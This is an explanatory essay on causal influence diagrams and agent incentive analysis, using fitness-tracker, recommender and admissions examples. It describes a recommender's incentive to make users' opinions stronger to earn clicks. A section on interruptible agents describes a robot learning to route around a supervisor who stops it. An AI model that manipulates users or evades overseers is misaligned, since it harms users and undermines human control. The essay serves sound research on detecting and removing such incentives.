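Suppose 80% of trackers have firmware that always reports activity correctly, and the other 20% have firmware that always swaps high and low. A system that sees only the firmware version scores 0.5, since the version doesn't indicate whether the user is active. A system that sees only the count scores 0.8, since the count still matches activity 80% of the time. A system that sees both can reverse the swapped readings and scores 1. The firmware version therefore raises the score by 0.2, but only if the system also sees the count.

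Once the system observes the firmware, learning who designed the tracker is useless. The designer affects the step count only through the firmware, so observing the firmware blocks the path from the designer to the step count.

Nonrequisite links can safely be removed all at once, unlike immaterial links. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that at least one optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. In the example with the two independent trackers, both links are requisite, so the test would not justify removing either.

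### What the test can prove

If an observation is nonrequisite, it has no value under any choice of parameters. Several researchers had proved this by 2001, including Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998. The converse, that every requisite observation has value under at least one choice of parameters, is harder to prove. Everitt and colleagues claim the first correct proof for a single decision, and report that two other groups found the result independently after their own preprint appeared.

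The standard theorem about d-separation isn't enough to prove the converse, because it only guarantees that X and the utility can be statistically dependent. The second tracker's reading, for example, is informative because it changes how confident the system should be, but it doesn't change the best achievable score. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct a model in which the score does change.

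The test can be useful even without numbers. The 2019 paper applies it to a well-known dispute about admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Two hypothetical universities both see only which department an applicant has chosen. The first uses this to admit the right number of students to each department. The second secretly wants to change the gender balance, and uses department choice as a proxy for gender.

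The arrows into the admission decision are identical in the two diagrams. In the first, department choice blocks the path from gender to the university's objective, so gender has no value of information. In the second, an arrow runs directly from gender to the objective, so gender may have value of information. This suggests that the second university may be using department choice to infer gender. One problem is that an outsider may not know a university's objective. Everitt and colleagues respond that the developers of a machine learning system at least know what they are training it to maximise.

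An agent may be unable to obtain information that has positive value. It can sometimes partially infer an unobserved variable, as it does with activity. If the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. But Carey and colleagues object that a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair, and they conclude that the 2019 incentives overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour. This is a fair criticism of using the value of information to predict what an agent will respond to, but the definition still measures what the information would be worth.

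### Perfect rationality

All of these values compare optimal policies, so using them as predictions assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. Everitt and colleagues admitted in 2019 that this is almost always unrealistic. They argued that rational behaviour is still a clue to what an agent is striving for, because it is the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent.

The value of information shows which predictions the defence supports more strongly. An agent that ignores the step count can score at most 0.5, which is 0.3 below the optimum, so any agent that scores more than 0.5 must use the count to some extent. An agent that scores at least 0.7, for example, needs p − q to be at least 2/3, so its recommendations must depend heavily on the count.

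The argument works for any observation, since an agent that ignores an observation loses at least that observation's value of information. If that value is 0.001, even a very good agent might ignore the observation. Hammond and colleagues allow for such agents, which accept a policy within some margin ε of the best one. The graph alone doesn't show how large the value is, and according to the 2021 paper, its results can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

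An agent can also reason perfectly from false beliefs. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee whose linesmen are always right about offside, but who believes they have taken bribes. He ignores their signals, which is sensible given his beliefs. In the correct model, the signals are extremely valuable, so ignoring them is a mistake. The 2019 paper lists this dependence on beliefs as a separate limitation.

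A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues restate, gives a partial answer. For almost all models that satisfy certain conditions, an agent that gets closer to optimal under *every* intervention must also have an increasingly accurate model of its environment. For example, a referee who makes nearly optimal decisions however his linesmen behave would need a fairly accurate model of their behaviour.

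But this requires much more of an agent than a good score in training. The theorem also requires that the decision not affect the utility through other variables. The calorie recommender meets this condition because its recommendation affects fitness directly, but a system that can earn clicks by shifting a user's opinions does not.

### Causal decision theory

The second assumption is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. Everitt and colleagues say that causal influence diagrams effectively make this assumption, because no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes. The main rival, evidential decision theory, judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it.

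In the fitness tracker, the two theories agree. Someone who sees only a high recommendation can infer that the user is probably active. But the system already has the step count, and its recommendation depends on nothing else except possibly chance, so its own choice provides no further evidence about activity. Similarly, for any decision in a causal influence diagram, once the decision's parents are given, the choice can be evidence only about variables downstream of it.

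The theories can disagree when something other than the observations links the agent's choice to the rest of the world. Suppose the developers ran an exact copy of the program on the same user's data yesterday. If the copy recommended high, they gave the user free training sessions that add 10 points of fitness. Today, a low recommendation adds 1 point more than a high one. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory.

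Today's recommendation can't affect what the copy recommended yesterday, so the diagram has no arrow from today's decision to the copy's output. The copy's output is a chance node with some fixed probability r of being high. Recommending high has an expected score of 10r and recommending low has an expected score of 10r + 1, so low is optimal whatever r is. However, the copy made the same recommendation as the program, so a program that recommends low gets 1 point and one that recommends high gets 10. Evidential decision theory favours high, since recommending high is strong evidence that the copy did too.

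The diagram is wrong because it holds r fixed while the policy varies. A modeller can avoid this by making the choice of program the decision, with arrows to both yesterday's output and today's. High is then worth 10 and low is worth 1, so causal decision theory gives the better answer. However, the decision-maker in this version is whoever selects the program.

This could matter for trained systems. If the training process includes the copy and keeps whichever program scores best, it will keep the one that recommends high, and the original diagram will predict the wrong behaviour. Everitt and colleagues accept that some agents don't reason causally, and suggest that somebody could develop a different theory of incentives for them.

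## The structural version: functions, noise variables and counterfactuals

So far, every node except the decisions has had a table of probabilities. Tables are enough to score a policy or to predict the average effect of an intervention. But suppose a recommender shows someone a political post and their opinions become stronger. We can't tell from a table whether their opinions would have stayed the same if they had seen an apolitical post. The table gives the proportion of users who react in a certain way to each post, but it doesn't link one person's reactions to different posts. Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that ordinary influence diagrams are adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactual reasoning.

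Carey and colleagues therefore replaced the tables with functions in 2020, and the 2021 *Agent Incentives* paper keeps this change.

### The definition

A **structural causal influence model**, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), has four components:

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle\mathcal{G},\boldsymbol{\mathcal{E}},\mathbf{F},P\rangle$$

- $\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram. Its nodes have sets of possible values, as before.
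- $\boldsymbol{\mathcal{E}}$ is a set of noise variables, one for every node in the diagram, including the decisions.
- **F** is a set of functions, one for every node *except* the decisions. Each function takes the values of a node's parents and its noise variable, and returns the value of the node.
- P is a probability distribution for the noise variables, which must be independent of each other.

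In the 2019 definition, E stood for the arrows and P for the probability tables. Once the noise and the decisions are fixed, the functions determine the values of all other variables.

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who described an informal version in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram". (Howard canonical form, a related construction, requires functions only downstream of decisions.)

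Their example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user. With some invented numbers, it could look like this:

- **D** is the post, which is either political (1) or apolitical (0).
- **O** is the user's opinion afterwards, which is either strong (1) or mild (0). It equals D, except that the noise flips it with probability 0.1.
- **U** is the number of clicks, given by U = O + 0.5(1 − D). A user with strong opinions clicks more, and apolitical posts attract some extra clicks of their own.

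The arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U. The system observes nothing before it chooses, and the noise variable for clicks has no effect.

A node's noise variable stands for everything that affects the node but doesn't appear in the diagram. Requiring independent noise means that nothing outside the diagram can affect two nodes. Suppose dramatic news makes users more opinionated and also makes them click more. The modeller has to draw the news as a chance node with arrows to both O and U, instead of leaving it in their noise. Otherwise d-separation would stop working, because two nodes with no path between them could still be correlated through their noise. This assumption is demanding because the modeller has to think of every common cause.

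### Adding a policy

A policy π supplies the missing function. It takes the values of the decision's parents and the decision's own noise variable, and returns a choice. The noise variable lets the policy randomise.

Adding π to the other functions turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model:

$$\mathcal{M}_\pi=\langle\boldsymbol{\mathcal{E}},\mathbf{V},\mathbf{F}\cup\{\pi\},P\rangle$$

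Here **V** is the set of all nodes. Interventions work as before, except that they replace functions instead of probability tables. They don't change the noise.

For a setting ε of all the noise variables, W(ε) is the value of a variable W, and W_x(ε) is the value W would have taken under do(X = x). Comparing the two for the same ε gives a counterfactual, because the noise represents everything about the user and the situation that would have stayed the same.

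The recommender has only two noise settings that matter:

| Noise in the opinion | Probability | Clicks if D = 1 | Clicks if D = 0 | Clicks if D = 1, but with the opinion that D = 0 would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flip | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The best policy is to show the political post, which is worth 0.9.

The last column is a **nested counterfactual**, written $U_{O_0}$. Its calculation starts with the opinion that the user would have had after the apolitical post, which is 0 without a flip. Putting that opinion into the function for clicks, while keeping the post political, gives 0 + 0.5(1 − 1) = 0. In symbols, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon)=U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o=O_d(\varepsilon)$.

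Switching to the apolitical post altogether would lose the system 0.3 clicks. Switching only the post's effect on opinion would lose it 0.8. The difference is the 0.5 clicks that the apolitical post's own appeal is worth.

### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues use the nested counterfactual to define what an agent could gain by influencing a variable. There is an **instrumental control incentive** on X, for given values of the decision's parents, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

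$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}\mid\mathbf{pa}_D,\pi^*\,]\neq\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid\mathbf{pa}_D,\pi^*\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. The 2021 definition leaves it unclear where the alternative decision d comes from. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues is more explicit, requiring that *some* alternative decision make the two sides differ.

In the recommender, the only optimal policy is D = 1. The two sides for d = 0 are 0.9 and 0.1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. In causal mediation analysis, the difference between the two sides is a "natural indirect effect" of the decision on utility through X.

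A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

The definition only requires the two sides to differ, in either direction, so this incentive doesn't imply that the system will push the user towards stronger opinions. Suppose the apolitical post's own appeal is worth 1.5 clicks rather than 0.5. That post then gets 1.6 clicks against the political post's 0.9, so the system chooses it and leaves most users with mild opinions. If the system could keep the apolitical post but have the political post's effect on opinion, it would get 2.4 clicks. There is therefore still an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the optimal policy doesn't act on it.

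Conversely, an agent can change a variable as a side effect without any incentive to control it. This matters for the fix that Everitt and colleagues propose for the recommender, which is to reward it for clicks *predicted* by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's actual opinion then has no effect on the reward, so the path to the reward through that opinion disappears.

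If the prediction model assumes that opinions stay mild, the reward is 0.5(1 − D). The system shows the apolitical post, and real clicks fall from 0.9 to 0.6. However, a model trained on logs of users whose opinions had already shifted in response to the posts would predict 0.9 clicks for the political post and 0.6 for the apolitical one. The system would go back to showing political posts and would leave 90% of users with strong opinions, although the new graph admits no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

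### Value of control

An instrumental control incentive concerns only what the agent can influence through its decision. The older concept of **value of control** is broader. A node X has positive value of control if the agent could score higher by choosing X's function as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{g^X}V^*_{g^X}>V^*$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable score in the original model, and $V^*_{g^X}$ is the best achievable score after a new function $g^X$ replaces X's own. The new function can use only X's existing parents and noise. Everitt and colleagues called this an "intervention incentive" in 2019. Carey and colleagues object to it for the same reason they object to observation incentives. Under this definition, a chess program would have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to make the opponent resign. But a positive value of control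 does show what a system could gain if it found a way to influence something its designers thought it couldn't.

In the simple fitness tracker, the step count matches activity 80% of the time and the system scores 0.8. If the system could redesign the step count, it would make the count match activity every time and score 1. Control of the step count is therefore worth 0.2.

A hard intervention on the step count would only lower the score to 0.5, as with the shaken trackers. Control of activity is also worth 0.2, but there a hard intervention is enough, because the system could make every user active and recommend "high" to everyone. The 2019 paper describes control of the step count as control for *information*, and control of activity as *direct* control.

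The graphical test for value of control has to exclude nonrequisite observations, which an optimal policy doesn't need. Deleting the information links from all of these observations gives the diagram's **minimal reduction**. A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

Suppose the system also observes the estimated distance, which is nonrequisite. The minimal reduction lacks the original graph's path estimate → recommendation → fitness, so improving the estimate can't help the system.

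Identifying instrumental control incentives doesn't require the minimal reduction, because a directed path from the only decision can't include an information link. Such a link would lead back into the decision and complete a cycle.

### Response incentives

A **response incentive** concerns influence in the other direction, from the environment to the decision. A policy responds to X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some noise setting ε, the decision changes:

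$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$$

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

The fitness tracker has a response incentive on activity, even though it never observes activity. Making an active user inactive would change some step counts, and the optimal policy depends on the step count.

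Everitt and colleagues apply the concept to a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of education, and the quality of education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are gender and high school.

Gender is nonrequisite, so there is no response incentive on it. High school is requisite, and race affects high school, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. The paper links this to **counterfactual fairness**. A model is counterfactually fair if, given an applicant's actual race and what the model observed about them, it would have the same chance of making each prediction if their race had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive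 on the sensitive attribute.

Value of information would be misleading here. When the model's inputs include the high school, adding race would not improve its predictions of grades, so race has no value of information, but the predictions still respond to race. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, race becomes useful information, but none of the remaining inputs depend on race, so the response incentive disappears. The predictions probably also become less accurate.

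The larger version of the fitness tracker shows how often the four concepts come apart. Suppose the system observes the step count, the estimated distance and the firmware version. The graph admits the following:

| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
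| Firmware version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tracker's designer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Estimated distance | No | No | No | No |
| Fitness | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

The system could gain from controlling the designer's skill, because a better designer would produce better firmware. Dirtying the gym clothes without exercising wouldn't make anyone fitter.

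Value of information and value of control don't require counterfactuals, because they compare only expected scores. Everitt and colleagues defined both in 2019 using only probability tables. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives need counterfactuals because a response incentive compares two decisions under the same noise, and an instrumental control incentive combines one decision with a consequence of another.

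### Dawid's objection

The main objection to the SCIM comes from Dawid, whose diagrams were its precursor. According to Everitt and colleagues' summary of his 2002 paper, he argued that modellers have to specify functions they may know nothing about, and that their arbitrary choices can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, uses the example of taking aspirin for a headache. We can describe each person by how long the headache would last with aspirin and how long it would last without. In his model, which measures time on a log scale, aspirin has the same effect on everyone if these two durations are perfectly correlated across people. If the correlation is weaker, aspirin helps some people more than others and might make some headaches last longer. Nobody can observe the same headache both with and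 without aspirin, so no amount of data will reveal the correlation.

The recommender has the same problem. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly the same table for opinions, with a 90% chance of a strong opinion after a political post and 10% after an apolitical one:

- **Flip.** This is the original model, where the same noise would flip the opinion after either post.
- **Separate draws.** Each user has two independent reactions, one for each post.
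- **Threshold.** There are ten equally common types of user. One has a strong opinion after either post, one has a mild opinion after either, and the other eight have a strong opinion only after the political post.

Suppose the system shows a user the political post and the user ends up with a strong opinion (D = 1 and O = 1). How many clicks would the apolitical post have got? Under the flip model, there was no flip, so the opinion would have been mild and the answer is 0.5. With separate draws, there is still a 10% chance of a strong opinion, so the expected answer is 0.6. The full set of answers is:

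| Mechanism | Political post, strong opinion | Political post, mild opinion | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Separate draws | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Threshold | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The averages are the same, so showing different posts to different users would never distinguish the mechanisms. But the answers for particular users differ between mechanisms, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 for the minority whose opinions stayed mild.

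Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, restates the objection in these terms. For questions about probabilities and interventions, the functions are harmless but add nothing, because every functional model that matches the same probabilistic model gives the same answers. He accepts that counterfactual questions about an individual case, such as whether a drug caused the illness of someone suing its manufacturer, require a functional model. But he argues that the answer should then usually be a range. In the recommender, the range would be 0.5 to 0.61 for users with strong opinions and 0.5 to 1.5 for the others.

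### Which incentives the objection affects

Value of information and value of control are safe, since they depend only on averages.

Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are more exposed, but the instrumental control incentive in the recommender turns out to be safe as well. It depends on how often the apolitical post would produce a strong opinion, and on how users with each opinion click after a political post:

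$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_0}\mid\pi^*]=\sum_{o}P(o\mid D=0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid D=1,o]=0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$$

Every term comes from the tables, so all three mechanisms give 0.1. This illustrates a general reply to Dawid. As *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) explains, if the graph and the available data determine the answer to a counterfactual question, every compatible functional model gives that answer.

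But the formula also assumes that the noise variables are independent, which experiments can test only in part. Randomly assigning opinions, if that were possible, could reveal a hidden common cause of opinions and clicks, but not whether the opinion a user *would have had* after an apolitical post is related to how they click after a political one.

The formula also fails if the post affects something else that influences both opinion and clicks. Suppose the post can make users angry. Angry users form strong opinions, and a user clicks only if they are angry *and* have a strong opinion. Half of users are angry after either post, so the expected number of clicks is always 0.5. There are two ways this could happen:

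- The post has no effect on anyone's anger. Swapping in the opinion from the other post then changes nothing, and there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion.
- Each post angers the half of users that the other one leaves calm. A user who is angry after the political post would then have had a mild opinion after the apolitical one, so the nested counterfactual is 0, and there *is* an instrumental control incentive.

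No experiment could distinguish these cases, but they differ in whether the incentive exists. The same can happen with response incentives. Suppose the system observes whether the user is angry and scores a point for choosing the post that suits their mood. In one case, changing the app's layout affects nobody's anger. In the other, it reverses everybody's. There is a response incentive on the layout only in the second case.

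These examples require the effects on different users to cancel out exactly. If the layout changes the proportion of angry users at all, it must change some individual's anger, whatever the functions are. The system's choice will then change too. Similarly, if political posts anger 90% of users and apolitical posts anger 10%, the optimal policy gets 0.9 clicks, while the nested counterfactual is 0 under the flip model and 0.09 with separate draws. Both values are far below 0.9, so uncertainty about which model is right hardly affects the conclusion.

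The objection does not apply to proofs that an incentive is absent, because the theorems of Everitt and colleagues cover every SCIM with a given graph, and therefore every possible choice of functions. If a graph has no path from the decision through the user's opinion to the reward, a modeller can rule out an instrumental control incentive on that opinion without knowing how opinions work. The approach therefore keeps most of its practical value, since ruling out incentives is the main thing a graph can do. The objection is much more serious for anyone who builds a specific SCIM and reports how strong an incentive is, or what would have happened to a particular user.

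A simulator's functions are known because somebody wrote them, so a developer can save the random numbers from one run, change the post and rerun the program to see what the same simulated user would have done. But a programmer could write the simulated user with a single flip or with separate draws, and tests against real users' behaviour wouldn't favour either version. The rerun would give 0.5 in one program and an average of 0.6 in the other, and the developer couldn't tell from either number what a real person would have done.

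## Why every arrow must be causal

An influence diagram can lead to good decisions even if some of its arrows don't represent causes. The woman choosing between the beach and the museum needs to know how likely nice weather is after each forecast. With suitable probabilities, an arrow from forecast to weather would lead her to the same choice as an arrow from weather to forecast, even though forecasts don't change the weather. Most of the incentive concepts do need causal arrows, because they depend on what would happen if something changed a variable other than the decision.

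### The older condition

The name "causal influence diagram" predates the AI research. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter used it in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* for diagrams that meet a weaker condition, which concerns only the effects of decisions. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, state the condition in terms of **unresponsiveness**. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, with everything outside the decision-maker's control held fixed, it would take the same value whatever she chose. The condition has two parts:

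- If no directed path runs from the decisions to a variable, the variable is unresponsive to them.
- If every directed path from the decisions to a variable passes through some set of nodes, the decisions can change the variable only by changing at least one of those nodes.

Ordinary influence diagrams can fail even this weaker condition. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin. She wins half the time whichever side she picks, so an ordinary diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from her bet to whether she wins. But on any particular toss, one side wins and the other loses, so her bet affects the outcome and the weaker condition requires the arrow.

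*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) doesn't require arrows between variables that the decisions can't affect to be causal. In one of its examples, a doctor assigns a treatment, which affects whether the patient takes a drug, which affects whether the patient recovers. The diagram also includes genotype, which the doctor can't change, so an arrow from genotype to recovery may represent only a correlation. The paper presents this as an advantage, because people can often make a decision without working out whether every dependency is causal.

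In 2019 Everitt and colleagues set a stronger requirement for their causal graphs, that an outside intervention on *any* node can affect its descendants but not its ancestors.

**Howard canonical form** is a stricter version of the older diagrams. Every chance node downstream of a decision must be a deterministic function of its parents, so the uncertainty moves into extra nodes that the decisions can't affect, such as a node for how a particular person's lungs would react to smoke.

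This is enough to work out whether a non-smoker would have got cancer if he had smoked. But the calculation holds fixed everything the decision can't affect, so we can't use it to work out whether the calorie recommender would have made a different recommendation to a less active user, which is the kind of question that response incentives involve. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider canonical form inadequate in *Agent Incentives*. The paper's appendix has two counterexamples to the weaker condition, one downstream of the decision and one upstream. Both are very abstract, so the versions below use the recommender and the fitness tracker.

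### A wrong arrow downstream of the decision

Suppose a political post always gives a user a strong opinion, an apolitical post always leaves the user with a mild one, and the user clicks exactly when their opinion is strong. In the notation of the appendix, X copies D and U copies X. The correct diagram is

- post → opinion → click

A careless modeller might draw this instead:

- post → opinion
- post → click

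If the system shows the political post with probability p, both diagrams give a probability p of a strong opinion and a click, and 1 − p of neither. This is true for every p, so no experiment that varies only the posts could distinguish the diagrams. Both also meet the weaker condition, because opinion and click are downstream of the post in each. They are even in canonical form, since nothing downstream of the post is random.

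Suppose somebody shows the user a political post but forces the user's opinion to stay mild. The user doesn't click in the correct diagram but does in the careless one. Therefore, only the correct diagram has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In the careless diagram, the change in opinion is a side effect that doesn't affect clicks.

Everitt and colleagues say that X also has positive value of control in their example. The correct diagram admits this, but a model with exact copying doesn't have it, because the system already gets a click every time. Adding some noise makes the value of control positive. Suppose 10% of users are contrarians, who react to each post in the opposite way. The correct diagram then has a new arrow from contrarian to opinion, while the careless diagram has new arrows from contrarian to both opinion and click. The two diagrams still give the same joint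 distribution under every policy.

The political post now gets 0.9 clicks on average. According to the correct diagram, a system that could control opinions directly would get 1, but according to the careless diagram it would still get 0.9.

The system shows the political post in either case, but the choice of diagram matters because the designers might later give the system another way to influence people, such as choosing which comments appear under a post. If some comments would win over the contrarians, the correct diagram predicts that a well-trained system will use them, while the careless diagram predicts that it has nothing to gain by doing so.

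### A wrong arrow upstream of the decision

In the appendix's other example, Y is 0 or 1 at random, X copies Y, and the agent sees X before it chooses. If the agent scores a point for matching X, its choice will depend on Y. Reversing the arrow, so that X is random and Y copies X, leaves every probability the same. The decision can't affect X or Y, so the weaker condition allows the arrow to point either way. But in the reversed diagram, changing Y doesn't change X, so the agent has no response incentive on Y.

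The fitness tracker has the same problem. Activity is high half the time, and the step count matches it 80% of the time. The reversed diagram fits the same data, with the step count high half the time and activity matching it 80% of the time. If everybody became inactive, the correct diagram predicts that 80% of step counts would be low, so the system would recommend "low" to 80% of users. The reversed diagram predicts no change in the step counts or the recommendations.

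| | Correct diagram | Wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommender with contrarians** | | |
| Best expected clicks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of controlling opinion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Yes | No |
| **Fitness tracker** | | |
| Best expected score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of also observing activity | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of controlling the step count | 0.2 | 0 |
| Response incentive on activity | Yes | No |

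A mistake like this could be serious in the university example, where race affects which high school an applicant attends and the model uses the high school to predict grades. Reversing the arrow between race and high school would fit the university's records equally well, but it would remove the response incentive on race. The university would then wrongly conclude that an optimal model could be counterfactually fair. Nobody would draw the reversed arrow by hand, but a program that chose arrows only by how well they fit the data could select it.

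### Value of information mostly survives

The table also shows that reversing the arrow doesn't change the value of observing activity. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on the value of information don't require causal arrows. Those results depend only on the probabilities of outcomes under each policy. Response incentives, instrumental control incentives and value of control do need causal arrows, because they all involve changing some variable other than the decision.

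However, the value of information can still be meaningless in a diagram that fails the older, weaker condition. Suppose the woman with the coin chooses a side and also whether to stake £1 at even odds or nothing at all. Her diagram has no coin and no arrow from the bet to winning, so an information link from winning to the bet wouldn't create a cycle. If she could see in advance whether she was going to win, she would stake £1 only when she was, for an average gain of £0.50. But nobody could ever make this observation, because whether she wins depends on which side she picks. (Seeing how the coin will land is at least conceivable, and would be worth £1.)

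*A Decision-Based View of Causality* explicitly rules out observing a variable before making a decision that can affect it. Calculating the value of information therefore requires a diagram that correctly shows what the decision affects, but not every arrow in it has to be causal.

### Interventions without a clear meaning

Heckerman and Shachter had good reasons for not requiring every arrow to be causal. Calling an arrow causal means making a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened on the variable at its start, and sometimes it isn't clear what that intervention would be.

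*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* uses the example of sex and breast cancer. We could change a person's sex by altering their chromosomes at conception or by operating at birth. Someone could reasonably believe that the first intervention would change the risk of breast cancer through the change of sex, and that the second wouldn't change the risk. On that view, "sex causes breast cancer" is true for the first intervention and false for the second, and do(sex = male) doesn't specify which one we mean.

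Even an intervention that sounds clear can have side effects. The same paper asks whether giving somebody stolen money, and telling them it is stolen, intervenes only on their wealth. It does if they don't care where money comes from. Otherwise it also affects their happiness directly. So we need to know some of the causal structure before we can decide whether an action is a clean intervention, which is awkward if we want to define causation in terms of interventions.

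A cylinder of gas with a movable lid is a harder case. If the lid can move freely, putting weights on it sets the pressure, which determines the volume. If somebody clamps the lid in place, they set the volume, which determines the pressure. The lid can't be free and clamped at the same time. An arrow from pressure to volume is right only when the lid can move, and drawing arrows in both directions would create a cycle.

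Heckerman and Shachter solve this by making the intervention an explicit decision node. The modeller adds a node for the chromosome surgery or the operation at birth and draws arrows from it to whatever it affects. For the cylinder, a single node for what to do with the lid can have arrows to both pressure and volume, so the modeller doesn't have to decide which causes the other.

If the modeller adds enough of these nodes, the weaker condition becomes as strong as the newer one. For example, the modeller could add a set decision for the user's opinion to the careless diagram of the recommender, with the options "mild", "strong" and "do nothing". In reality, setting the opinion to mild prevents the click, so the click responds to the new decision. The weaker condition then requires a directed path from the set decision to the click. A set decision can have an arrow only to the variable it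 sets, so the modeller has to add the missing arrow from opinion to click. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* proves more generally that, in a diagram with no superfluous arrows, every arrow is causal if every chance node with children has a set decision. Everitt and colleagues accept that adding decision nodes everywhere has this effect.

The practical disagreement is about whether modellers should have to specify their interventions. This hardly matters for variables inside a computer, because an engineer can overwrite the step count or the reward. It matters much more in the university example. Changing the race recorded on an applicant's form wouldn't change which high school they attended, so the prediction would stay the same, but being born into a family of a different race might change both the school and the prediction. The response incentive on race depends on which of these interventions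 the modeller means, and a single node called "race" doesn't specify that.

### Whose causal structure?

Everitt and colleagues describe the arrows as reflecting the causal structure of the environment. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) instead use the diagrams to represent the problem that a learning algorithm is *solving*, which may not match the process that generates its training data.

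They study agents whose actions somebody or something can override, such as a robot with a supervisor who sometimes stops it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a delivery robot can take a long route worth 6 or a short route worth 10. The short route goes past a supervisor, who stops the robot half the time, and a stopped robot earns nothing. What the robot learns depends on the training method:

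| Training method | Short route | Long route | Robot learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search for the policy with the most reward, e.g. evolution strategies | 5 | 6 | Long route |
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Short route |
| Sarsa, updating on the next action the robot actually took | 5 | 6 | Long route |
| Sarsa, updating on the next action its policy would pick | 10 | 6 | Short route |

Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. When the supervisor steps in, the robot's log shows that it stopped, so this counts against "stop" and not against "carry on". The estimate for "carry on" stays at 10. Q-learning then values the short route on the assumption that the robot will take the best action when it gets there, as if the supervisor didn't exist. (If the log recorded the action that the robot *intended*, "carry on" would average 5 and the robot would learn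 the long route.)

Langlois and Everitt prove that solutions to the Q-learning objective are always optimal for a version of the environment without any overrides. They therefore draw the diagram for direct reward maximisation with an arrow from the supervisor's rule to the robot's actions, and it admits an incentive to avoid the supervisor. Their Q-learning diagram omits the arrow and doesn't admit the incentive, even though the supervisor still stops the actual robot. The drawback is that a robot that ignores overrides will also fail to avoid damage that stops it from carrying out its chosen actions.

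The arrows in the Q-learning robot's diagram are causal, but they describe what interventions would do in an imaginary environment where nobody interferes. A modeller who carefully drew the robot's real environment instead would wrongly expect the robot to get around the supervisor. The modeller therefore has to understand the training algorithm as well as the world. Sometimes no diagram is adequate. The version of Sarsa that updates on the robot's actual actions doesn't correspond to a well-defined optimisation problem, so Langlois and Everitt could draw only a partial diagram for it.

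### Knowing the graph

The main drawback of requiring causal arrows is that somebody has to know what causes what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that all causal models have this problem, but say it is less severe here because many of the causal relationships follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective.

This reply works for some arrows. The fitness tracker's developers know that the recommendation depends only on the step count, because they chose the inputs. But they didn't design the user. In the recommender, the most important arrow runs from opinion to click, and the developers can't find out whether it exists just by showing people different posts. With contrarians in the population, they would see that users with strong opinions click more often than others who saw the same post. The careless diagram predicts this too, since being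 a contrarian affects both. To settle the question, they would need to change people's opinions without using the posts and see whether the clicks change.

The reply works best when designers can remove an arrow themselves. For example, if they reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, they can check in the code that the user's current opinion isn't an input. But they have to keep the prediction model fixed. If they retrain it every week on the latest clicks, this week's posts can affect next week's rewards through the user's opinion, which restores the path they removed.

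## Several decisions by one agent: perfect and sufficient recall

An agent with one decision can find its best policy by picking the best option for each thing it might observe. With two decisions this can go wrong, because the best rule for one may depend on the rule for the other. Suppose D₁ and D₂ both have arrows into a utility node U, and the diagram has no other arrows. The utility is:

| | D₂ = 0 | D₂ = 1 |
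|---|---|---|
| **D₁ = 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **D₁ = 1** | 0 | 2 |

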